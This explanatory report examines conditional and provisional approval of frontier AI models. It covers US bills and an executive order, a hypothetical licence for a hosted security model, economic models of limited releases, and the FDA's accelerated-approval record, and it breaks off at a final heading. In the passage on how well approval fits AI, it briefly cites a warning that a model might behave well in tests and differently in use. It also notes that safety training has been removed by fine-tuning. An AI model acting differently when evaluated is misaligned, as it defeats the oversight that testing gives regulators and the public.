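# Conditional and Provisional Approval of Frontier AI Models

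## What is a conditional approval of an AI model?

A conditional approval of an AI model is a regulator's permission to release the model before anyone has fully established that it is safe. In return, the developer accepts limits, such as restrictions on who may use the model. The developer must also give the regulator further studies and reports, and it can lose the permission. Drug regulators have long given such permissions, and versions exist for nuclear reactors and driverless cars.

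Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Policymakers define them differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, defines them as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training, including later rounds, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its top tier of developers starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on classified tests of hacking skill.

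### How a model reaches its users

A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts these numbers. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, which then used the vast majority of the computing power, the model learns from a huge body of text, often a sizeable share of the useful internet. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further for a narrower role, such as a helpful assistant. Training takes months, and developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and can test each one. A regulator with access could therefore learn roughly what was coming before the model was finished.

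Testing continues before release. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Salvador wants such tests to look for the worst a model can do, using whatever techniques its future users will have. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too, because researchers have removed models' safety training that way. A test result therefore applies to a model released in a particular way, and the same weights may be acceptable when users must log in to a company's service but not when anyone can download them for free.

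The two main ways to release a model are to host it or to publish its weights. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or its partners run. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection that other companies' software can use. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model.

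Most conditions are workable because the developer hosts the model. Every request to a hosted model passes through machines the developer controls, so even after release the developer can turn away an account, cap the number of requests, block a topic, swap in a different version or shut the service down without the user's cooperation. Nobody can do this to a copy on someone else's hard drive. Hosting doesn't fully protect the weights, however. Salvador cites researchers who recovered part of the weights of several commercial models by querying their public APIs.

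Models also change after release. Developers keep fine-tuning them, often to fix newly found vulnerabilities. Scaffolding, the software around a model, can also make it more capable without changing its weights. For example, the software might ask the model the same question many times and keep the best answer. A model that a regulator approved in January may be rather more capable by December.

### Approval, and what only resembles it

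Salvador defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works this way for medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft designs. The FDA got this power after an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937 that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

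A conditional approval stays valid only while the developer keeps within stated limits and performs stated duties, which usually include finishing the proof of the model's safety or benefit. A full approval has no end date and requires no further proof, though the developer may still have to report accidents or keep to certain uses. A provisional approval expires on a set date unless the regulator renews it or converts it into a full one. An approval can be both conditional and provisional, which helps the regulator because a developer that has not delivered a required study by the end date has a weak case for renewal.

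A developer can also choose to limit a release, starting with a small group and then widening access. Executive Order 14409 built a federal programme on that basis. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The White House said this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer that skips a step breaks no rule in it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, nevertheless argues that the administration's later use of export controls turned the arrangement into "de facto licensing". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under these laws, developers publish safety plans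 but do not have to wait for anyone to accept them.

Some bills would also let the government halt a model that needed no permission in the first place. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A second bill from the same month would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems. It would also require developers to keep the means to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026).

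Salvador sees little difference between a power to halt and a power to approve. A regulator that can force a recall also controls, in effect, what companies dare to release, and is "an approval regulator in all but name". The FDA's record suggests otherwise. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, places the peak of the agency's power just before a drug goes on sale, when the company earns nothing until it satisfies the agency. After that point, the institute found, the agency can do significantly less and succeeds significantly less often. The institute is probably right, because a slow or short-staffed regulator holds up a product that needs its approval, but leaves the product on sale if it only has the power to halt.

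### What the conditions can cover

The most familiar limit is on who may use the model. A regulator might restrict a model with strong hacking skills to organisations that need to defend their own networks, such as the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that Executive Order 14409 singles out for help with security tools.

A limit on quantity might cap the number of customers or requests per day. Rare failures occur roughly in proportion to use, so a cap limits how many harms can happen before anyone notices a pattern.

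A limit on purpose could allow customers to scan their own software for flaws but forbid them to scan anyone else's. It also makes the model easier for the regulator to assess. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style testing suits specific applications best, because nobody can list in advance all the harms that a general-purpose model might do. Approving a model for only one purpose makes it somewhat more like a specific application. Salvador applies this idea by letting a developer whose model fails a requirement ask to narrow the planned deployment. The developer can then pass without meeting the requirement.

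Safeguards are protections that the developer must keep running while the model is in service, such as a filter that blocks requests for help making a pathogen. Salvador's list includes emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring and security standards for the data centres that hold the weights.

Studies and reports matter most when the first decision was based on limited evidence. A developer might have to repeat its capability tests every few months with the newest scaffolding and report every serious incident. It might also have to run a confirmatory study to test whether the early evidence was right. For example, if a model's safeguards held up against forty hired testers before release, the study would measure whether they also hold up against its actual users.

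Some changes should need fresh permission, and the *FRONTIER Act* offers a usable definition of them. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding a feature. Under the bill, such a change leads to a disclosure, but a licence could make the developer wait for the regulator's decision. Salvador describes a lighter process for routine repairs, in which the developer tells the regulator that it plans to fine-tune the model and the model generally stays in service. If the change is large enough, the developer and regulator rerun a sample of the tests.

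Finally, the permission may expire, say twelve months after the regulator grants it. Salvador sees no need for regular renewal since the frontier moves so quickly, presumably because a newer model will soon replace the old one. That makes sense for a model whose developer has already proved its case. If the proof is unfinished, though, an end date makes the regulator review the evidence again and decide.

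A hypothetical licence shows how these parts work together. A company called Northfield has a hosted model called Heron that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Early tests of its safeguards were promising but brief.

1. Northfield may give access only to hospitals, banks, utilities and software maintainers on the regulator's list, up to 400 organisations and two million requests a day.
2. These organisations may use Heron only to find and repair flaws in software that they own or maintain.
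3. Northfield must keep a log of all use, block requests for working attack code, and be able to cut off any user within an hour.
4. Northfield must report serious incidents within three days and, by the end of month nine, deliver a study of how often real users got past the safeguards.
5. Northfield needs fresh permission before it offers fine-tuning, connects Heron to new tools or releases the weights.
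6. The permission ends after twelve months unless the regulator renews it or converts it into full approval.

The licence bars Northfield from releasing the weights. If it did release them, it could no longer count requests to the published copies or cut anyone off from them, so it would be unable to comply with most of the licence. Northfield's study is due three months before the permission ends, which gives the regulator time to read it and ask for more information.

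### Where the idea came from

Comparisons between AI and medicines are older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt published the article "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. The idea reached a much wider public on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses about the new chatbots.

At the hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that would follow models in use and have authority "to call things back". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, along with set tests before deployment and independent audits. He also defended releasing models while they were still fairly weak, so that people could find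 their limits in use. Marcus's review and Altman's gradual release are in tension, and a conditional approval is one way to have some of both.

At the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed creating a new agency. She preferred that existing regulators enforce rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator John Kennedy, who had asked Marcus for specifics, said he was not sure he agreed with the safety review. By July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought that any enforcement before release looked like "a distant prospect". Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the hearing, returned to the idea in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for government testing before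 marketing them.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) defined approval regulation as a set of minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. They doubted that a simple version would suit frontier AI. The same year, Salvador produced a full blueprint for an approval regime, modelled mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs.

That scheme has two major gates. A developer must first get permission to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its application covers the design, the data, the schedule and the security of the data centres, and the developer must also predict how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints. If a checkpoint falls outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its forecast, and the regulator can demand tighter security or, in extreme cases, pause the run. A developer that predicts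 too high pays for protections that the model did not need.

During training, the regulator and the developer list the requirements for release and plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After the experiments, the regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them and checks the developer's arguments before deciding whether to allow deployment. If satisfied, it issues a "model deployment card" that sets out the conditions of use, and any deployment the card doesn't cover is illegal. Inspections and repeat tests follow, and the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval.

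In the terms above, Salvador's scheme is close to a full approval with restrictions on use. Salvador wants the requirements, taken together, to give high confidence that the model is ready, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write them. Salvador counts both drawing up a complete list and proving each item by experiment among the "deep" challenges, which need significant further work. A developer that cannot show its model meets a requirement can do more testing, change the model or narrow the deployment. The scheme does not allow the developer to release the model first and complete the proof afterwards.

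## When is a limited release better than refusing or approving outright?

A limited release makes sense when evidence from real use could change the regulator's decision and the regulator can still act on that evidence. A limited release produces it while exposing few people to the model. Approving a harmful model outright causes harm that more testing might have prevented, and refusing a good one denies people benefits they may never learn they missed.

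### A worked example

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 0.8 probability of being safe and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. At full scale, a safe model is worth +1 to society per period and a harmful one −10. Fully releasing the model is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 per period on average. Refusing it is worth 0, so refusing is better than full release.

The regulator could instead allow one period at 10% scale, at an expected loss of 0.12. Suppose this trial detects a harmful model 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and the regulator withdraws every model it finds harmful. The probability that the model is harmful and the trial misses it is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so each later period at full scale has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.6.

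| Decision | First period | Each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Trial at 10% scale, then decide | −0.12 | +0.6 |

The first period after the trial makes up for the trial's losses, but only because the trial detects harm well. If it catches a fraction d of harmful models, each later period is worth 0.8 − 2(1 − d), which reaches zero at d = 0.6. The trial therefore has to catch at least 60% of harmful models, even ignoring its own losses. Below that, a model with a clean result is still too risky to release, so the trial can't change the regulator's decision.

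Withdrawal matters as much as detection. Suppose detection stays at 90%, but withdrawal succeeds only with probability w and a failure leaves the model in full use, as might happen if its weights leaked and spread. Each later period is then worth −1.2 + 1.8w, so withdrawal has to work at least two-thirds of the time. If a failed withdrawal left the model with only the original 10% of users, the plan would still be worth 0.42 per period even if every withdrawal failed. Keeping a trial small and contained can therefore partly make up for a limited ability to end it.

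Outright approval is better than a trial when the risk is low and the model won't be in use for long. Suppose the chance of harm is 1%, and a full release can't be undone. Full release is then worth 0.89 per period. A trial is worth about 0.8 less than that in the first period and only 0.09 more in each later one, so it needs nine later periods to make up the difference.

### Approving, watching and withdrawing

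*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2021) presents a more general economic model of this problem, in which a product is either good or bad for society and nobody knows which. Testing before release costs money. After release, evidence arrives for free, but society now gains from a good product or suffers from a bad one. The evidence is noisy, so the regulator's estimate moves up and down as it comes in. Withdrawal is permanent and, in the basic version, costs nothing.

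The best policy sets three cut-offs for the regulator's estimate of the probability that the product is good. In a made-up example, the regulator might reject the product if the estimate falls to 20%, approve it if the estimate reaches 75%, and keep testing in between. After approval, it might withdraw the product if the estimate falls to 40%. The withdrawal cut-off is never higher than the approval cut-off, so a product can stay on sale with evidence that would not have got it approved. This makes sense because withdrawal is permanent, and a product that looks doubtful today may look better after another month of data.

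Henry and colleagues then add to their model a firm that earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Without regulation, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The regulator controls approval and withdrawal, but the firm pays for the tests and can stop testing. If most of the benefit of a good product goes to other people, the firm has too little reason to keep testing. The regulator should then make the cut-offs for both approval and withdrawal more lenient than would otherwise be ideal, and should not add legal liability for harm. If the firm captures most of the benefit, the regulator can keep the ideal cut-offs and use liability to discourage excessive testing.

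It isn't obvious which case fits frontier AI. Developers charge for their models, but when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, most of the people who benefit pay the developer nothing. Henry and colleagues also note that a regulator able to subsidise testing without constraint could reach the ideal outcome, so it wouldn't have to choose.

It is optimistic to assume that an approval can be withdrawn at no cost. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) studied a case where information arrives only after the firm acts and undoing the action is costly. They found that, under some conditions, the regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider. Provisional approval commits the regulator to reconsidering, so it suits products that are fairly cheap to withdraw.

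### Spreading a technology gradually

Henry and colleagues treat release as all or nothing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a new technology should spread through an economy with many sectors. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capability, and some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

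A sector should adopt the technology when the gain today exceeds the expected loss, which is

μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss if the sector is stuck).

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05), and half the sectors would be stuck (η = 0.5). The product of the three is 0.5% a year. μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster, reaching about 8% after 20 years. Adoption therefore starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and usually speeds up later.

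In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption partly because the technology's damage grows faster too, and partly because they discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a damage of 1 a year that grows by 2.6% has a present value of about 71, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500. The present value of the benefits rises in the same way, so a few years' delay loses little by comparison. When the possible damage is small relative to output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The 40 and 60 years are poor guides to any real timetable because they depend heavily on two growth rates close to the discount rate.

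The advice about the order of adoption is more robust. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They prove that a regulator who knows roughly which sectors are low-damage can always improve on a free market by letting those sectors adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date. A licence that gives hospitals and software maintainers access first follows the same logic.

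Acemoglu and Lensman assume, however, that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. On that assumption, a trial reveals nothing that waiting would not. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumed instead that regulators learn about harms from real use, and found that this generally favours faster adoption because harms come to light sooner. In an earlier op-ed, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing.

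Both assumptions are partly true of AI. Before the public has access to a model, researchers can find out whether it will help to design a pathogen, but they can't find out how millions of teenagers will behave after a year of talking to it. The case for a limited release is strongest for questions that can only be answered once the public is using the model.

### Testing on a limited group

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contains the economic theory closest to conditional approval. Its model has two periods. In the first, the regulator can allow full release or cap the number of users, which the economists call beta testing. In the second, everyone sees the results, and the regulator either allows full release or orders withdrawal. Harm to society is proportional to the number of users, and the developer expects less harm than the regulator does.

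The regulator first compares the AI's value to one more user with the expected harm to everyone from that user's access. If the value is greater, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise, it caps the number of users. The cap depends on how much the information would be worth later, the net harm expected from each test user now, and how quickly information accumulates. Guerreiro and colleagues set the chance of a useful result at (m/k)^α, where m is the number of test users, k is the number that guarantees a result, and α is less than 1. The first few users therefore provide the most information, so some testing is always better than none. If each test also had a fixed cost, the regulator would refuse some systems without testing them.

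To apply their rule to the worked example, suppose that the chance of a result is the square root of the share of the population in the trial, and that the regulator refuses the model if there is no result. If there is one later period to benefit from the result, the best trial covers about 6% of the population. With two later periods it covers 25%, and with four it covers everyone. A trial on the whole population is optimal only because the theory assumes that the regulator can switch the model off for everyone at the end.

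Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why the regulator should use permissions rather than taxes or lawsuits. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so the threat of liability doesn't slow it down enough. A tax on expected harm would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, which it could misreport to pay less. A cap on users works whatever the developer believes. The result is less settled than it looks, however, because in the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* the same economists found that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the ideal.

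Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. As a real example, they now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

In their theory, a regulator gains nothing from beta testing when nobody can reverse the release, because it cannot use the results. It should instead approve the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and refuse the rest.

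### How well this fits AI

A small trial may miss the harm. Heron, the hypothetical model in the licence above, may handle up to two million requests a day, or about 550 million by the end of month nine. Suppose it causes a serious harm once in every billion requests. The trial has only about a 42% chance of producing even one case, well below the 60% needed in the worked example. After full release, a service handling three billion requests a day would cause about three such harms daily. The trial's users are hospitals and banks, so it also reveals little about what criminals would do with the model. Some harms barely exist at small scale, such as mass unemployment or the effect on an election when most voters get their news from the same few models.

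Other harms are hard to reverse even if the regulator notices them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to roll back their use, even if it becomes clear that pupils learn less. Published weights are a clearer example, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. The obstacles differ between hosted and open-weight models, but in both cases the regulator should judge before the trial starts whether withdrawal would work.

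The probabilities are shaky. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median AI expert's estimate of existential risk in a survey, about 10%, to allow for lesser harms. That is reasonable for an illustration, but a regulator could hardly defend it in court. The size of the harm matters even more. If a harmful model were worth −100 instead of −10, the trial in the worked example would have to catch 96% of harmful models to break even.

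Carpenter and Ezell see this as one of the two greatest obstacles to an "FDA for AI," along with enforcing the tests and restrictions. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong. For instance, they know that many drugs strain the liver, how to measure the damage, and how often it leads to a transplant or death. But nobody can list all the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone assign them probabilities. Red teaming helps, but testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a model might learn to behave well in tests and differently in use.

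Unknown probabilities also affect how the regulator behaves. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions outsiders will judge once the outcome is known. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it expects no new information. A limited release can therefore be a way to avoid blame. The way to check for this is to ask whether the regulator can name a result that would make it widen access.

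Carpenter and Ezell also ask what exactly the regulator has approved. A drug is a fixed molecule, so regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model keeps changing after release, so six months of reassuring data on one version may be little evidence that the next is safe. A limited release is therefore most useful when the developer keeps the model stable or the regulator has good reason to think the changes don't matter.

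Finally, harms from AI can spread well beyond the people who use it. The worked example assumes that 10% of the use causes 10% of the harm, which is roughly right for bad medical advice but wrong for a computer virus, which a single user can write and release. If a harmful model did its full damage at 10% scale, the expected value of the trial period would be 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.92 instead of −0.12, and it would take four later periods to make up the loss. In such cases, the choice of first users matters more than their number. Carpenter and Ezell add that failed drugs tend to be harmless once shelved, whereas thieves could steal and run a model that its developer never released. Even refusal is therefore worth somewhat less than 0.

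They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect that better tests and experience with lighter rules could remove some of the obstacles. They concede that the worst harms might occur before this gradual learning is done.

### The cost of delay

Critics of approval think delay is the greater danger. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to talk of such a regime in the Trump administration, gives the example of beta blockers, a common heart medicine. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and approved it for high blood pressure and angina only in 1978. The essay cites estimates that such delays kill thousands of people a year. Officials get blamed when an approved drug kills someone but not when a delayed one would have saved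 someone, so the deaths from delay form an "invisible graveyard". On this view, delaying a frontier model could do even more harm, because it would hold back medicine, security and business at once.

The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes with the 10 to 15 months many AI models last. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the drug figure covers the whole process from discovery to registration. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. But the short life of AI models is still a problem for any regulator.

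Castro makes a similar case from aviation in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, where he says safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Henry and colleagues report a much quicker review for the Boeing 737 MAX, which was certified 394 days after its first flight, and they link that speed to the FAA's practice of delegating checks to manufacturers. The US government grounded the plane after two fatal crashes.

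Conditional approval is meant to shorten the delay. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields of medicine, most or all new drugs are now approved on surrogate endpoints, early measures such as tumour size that stand in for survival. Patients get the drug sooner, and the company promises to confirm its benefit later, though many of the promised studies have gone unfinished. Henry and colleagues argue that regulators should have approved COVID-19 vaccines earlier and learned more from their use, because the wider benefits were so large. Even the "invisible graveyard" essay accepts that it is reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models.

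Whether conditional approval speeds up access depends on what would happen otherwise. It gets a model to some users sooner than refusal or a demand for full proof would, but it delays access for everyone else compared with a system in which developers need no permission. If a model lasts 10 to 15 months and the study takes nine, the wider public gets between one and six months of use. A regulator can limit the harm from this delay by starting with the users who gain most and pose the least risk, by asking for results in weeks where possible, and by letting evidence on one model count towards approval of its close successors.

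The reply does not answer the critics' other objections. The essay argues that large companies can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups and universities cannot. Castro fears that officials would use approvals as political leverage, and points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have been very different if the government could have blocked the company's commercial releases. Conditional approval may increase this risk, because an agency that chooses a model's first 400 customers has more favours to give than one that can only approve or refuse a release.

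Castro also expects foreign developers to publish the weights of comparable models whatever the US government decides. If they do, restricting an American model would prevent less harm than the worked example assumes, because some of that harm would come from the foreign models anyway. A limited release could still give defenders time to use the model to repair their systems before attackers get something as good.

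## Were the studies promised under FDA accelerated approval carried out?

Companies have carried out most of the studies they promised under accelerated approval, the FDA's best-known conditional approval for drugs, but many came years late and many never tested whether patients lived longer or felt better. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by an advocacy group that supports the programme, counts 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open. One drug can have several approvals, because the FDA approves it separately for each disease or group of patients.

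### How accelerated approval works

The programme began in 1992 as a response to AIDS. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper from a US institute that assesses the value of medicines, traces it to the delays that strict trial standards caused for patients with a fatal disease (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026).

The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and affect either a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" or a clinical result that appears earlier than death or irreversible harm. The FDA also considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

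Surrogate endpoints stand in for clinical endpoints, which measure how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA accepts some well-established surrogates for ordinary full approval, such as lower LDL cholesterol as a sign that a drug will prevent heart disease. Accelerated approval allows surrogates whose link to the outcome is plausible but unproven. For a surrogate to be reliable, the outcome must change when a treatment changes the surrogate. Correlation alone doesn't show this. For example, yellow fingers are correlated with lung cancer, but cleaning them doesn't reduce the risk of the disease.

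The company still needs substantial evidence that its drug affects the surrogate. It normally also has to run a confirmatory trial, while the drug is on sale, to find out whether that effect helps patients. In the Northfield example, the early tests of Heron's safeguards are the surrogate and the behaviour of real users is the outcome.

### One drug from application to full approval

Merck's Keytruda, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, went through the process quickly. The FDA currently advises companies to agree with it on the design of the confirmatory trial soon after mid-stage trials and before they apply. The application often contains little data. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that later became full approvals in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The trials behind these approvals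 had a median of 143 patients. More than two-thirds had no comparison group, and 84% measured response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

In 2014, the FDA gave Keytruda accelerated approval for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, which allowed Merck to start selling it for that use. After accelerated approval, a company has to finish its confirmatory trial and send the results to the FDA, which decides whether they verify the benefit. The FDA gave Keytruda full approval in 2015, whereas the median wait in Tibau and colleagues' sample was 3.1 years.

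Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Keytruda significantly improved ten-year survival compared with earlier treatments. Merck credits accelerated approval with bringing the drug to patients about three years sooner. That estimate seems high for melanoma, where full approval came the next year, but Merck may be including other cancers.

### How many trials were late?

The main official audit is *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covered all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to the end of 2021, using the agency's public database and interviews with its staff. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of the approvals, and for 35 of those, about a third, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between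 five and almost twelve years late.

Most of the 104 incomplete cases had not yet missed a deadline, which makes the figure less alarming. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, notes in its account of the audit that 70 of the 278 approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, while completed trials had taken 48 months on average. However, the count of 35 overdue cases leaves out every trial that finished late, because the inspector general looked for missed dates only among incomplete trials.

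In October 2023, 12 cancer drugs were overdue for confirmation, according to *FDA Panel To Consider Strategies For Timely Completion* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Some of their approvals were "delinquent", meaning the trial was late or never finished. Others were "dangling", meaning the trial had failed but the approval remained.

Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009, had gone the longest without a completed confirmatory trial, at 14 years. Its current owner and the FDA have agreed on a new trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

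For non-cancer drugs, even the planned timetables for confirmatory trials are long. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes research by Liu, Reynolds and colleagues on all 50 non-cancer accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2024. The median plan allowed 4.6 years after approval to submit the confirmatory trial. Of the 50 approvals, 19 had become full, 3 had been withdrawn and 28 were still open after a median of 3.7 years. Many of those 28 could therefore still be on schedule even though the drug's benefit is unproven.

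### How many drugs failed?

A trial can finish on time and show that the drug doesn't help. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA data to identify 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, of which 46 had more than five years of follow-up. In confirmatory trials, 20 of the 46 had been shown to extend patients' lives or improve their quality of life, 19 had not, and 7 had no result yet.

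The FDA's decisions were more favourable than these results. It had converted 29 of the 46 into full approvals, and 10 had been withdrawn. Only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, so at least nine of the 29 full approvals were for drugs without that evidence.

Some drugs given accelerated approval will turn out not to work, because the FDA approves them on the basis that they probably will. If none ever failed, the FDA would probably be rejecting too many. But drugs that don't work harm patients if they stay in use, and the FDA's record of withdrawing them is mixed.

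A drug may still be useful even if a trial finds no gain in survival. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that some trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse. Many patients in both groups then take it, which makes any difference in survival harder to see. Other trials are too small to detect a difference reliably.

The FDA has also granted full approval after a trial missed its main goal. Elevidys, which costs $3.2 million per patient, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Families and advocates argued that gains on other measures, such as the time a child took to stand up, mattered to them. The FDA accepted this argument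 for children who could still walk, although the trial's design did not allow firm conclusions about those measures.

### What counted as confirmation?

Full approval often relies on another surrogate. Liu and colleagues found 48 conversions among the cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023:

| Main basis for full approval | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 |
| Progression-free survival | 21 |
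| Response rate, with or without duration of response | 7 |
| Converted despite a negative trial | 1 |

Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Measuring it in a randomised trial gives better evidence than a response rate with no comparison group, so many of these drugs passed a harder test the second time. But progression-free survival can still mislead. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that some drugs that slowed cancer at first turned out to shorten patients' lives, most often because they were toxic or had only a small effect on the tumour.

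In 30 of the 48 conversions, the full approval was for a different use from the accelerated approval, such as an earlier stage of treatment, so the patients may differ too. A drug that helps people with early disease may do less for the very sick people who received it first.

Outside cancer, 10 of the 19 conversions to full approval in AJMC's account relied on surrogate endpoints, and 7 of the 19 used the same endpoint as the original approval. Measuring the same surrogate again can confirm that a drug affects it, but it can't show that the surrogate predicts a benefit to patients.

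*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs with accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2017, found that for 23 of them, every trial the FDA required had a surrogate as its main endpoint. Companies could complete those trials without establishing whether the drugs had a clinical benefit.

Many surrogates have little evidence behind them. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers* (Jordan, 2024) describes a study in *JAMA* led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach. His team took 37 surrogates for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer from the FDA's list of acceptable endpoints. For each, they searched for meta-analyses, studies that pool many trials, to see whether drugs that improved the surrogate also improved patients' health. They found none for 22 of the 37, and few of the others had strong evidence. This means nobody had published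 a systematic check of those 22 surrogates, though it doesn't prove that they are bad. The FDA's list also isn't limited to surrogates for accelerated approvals.

Alzheimer's disease shows that a reasonable surrogate can fail to predict whether patients benefit. Many researchers think that plaques of a protein called amyloid beta trigger the brain damage, so the FDA has accepted clearing them as a surrogate. Companies have run large trials of eight antibodies that clear plaque. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, these had a strong effect on plaque, but only two showed any sign of slowing patients' decline.

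### Why trials stall

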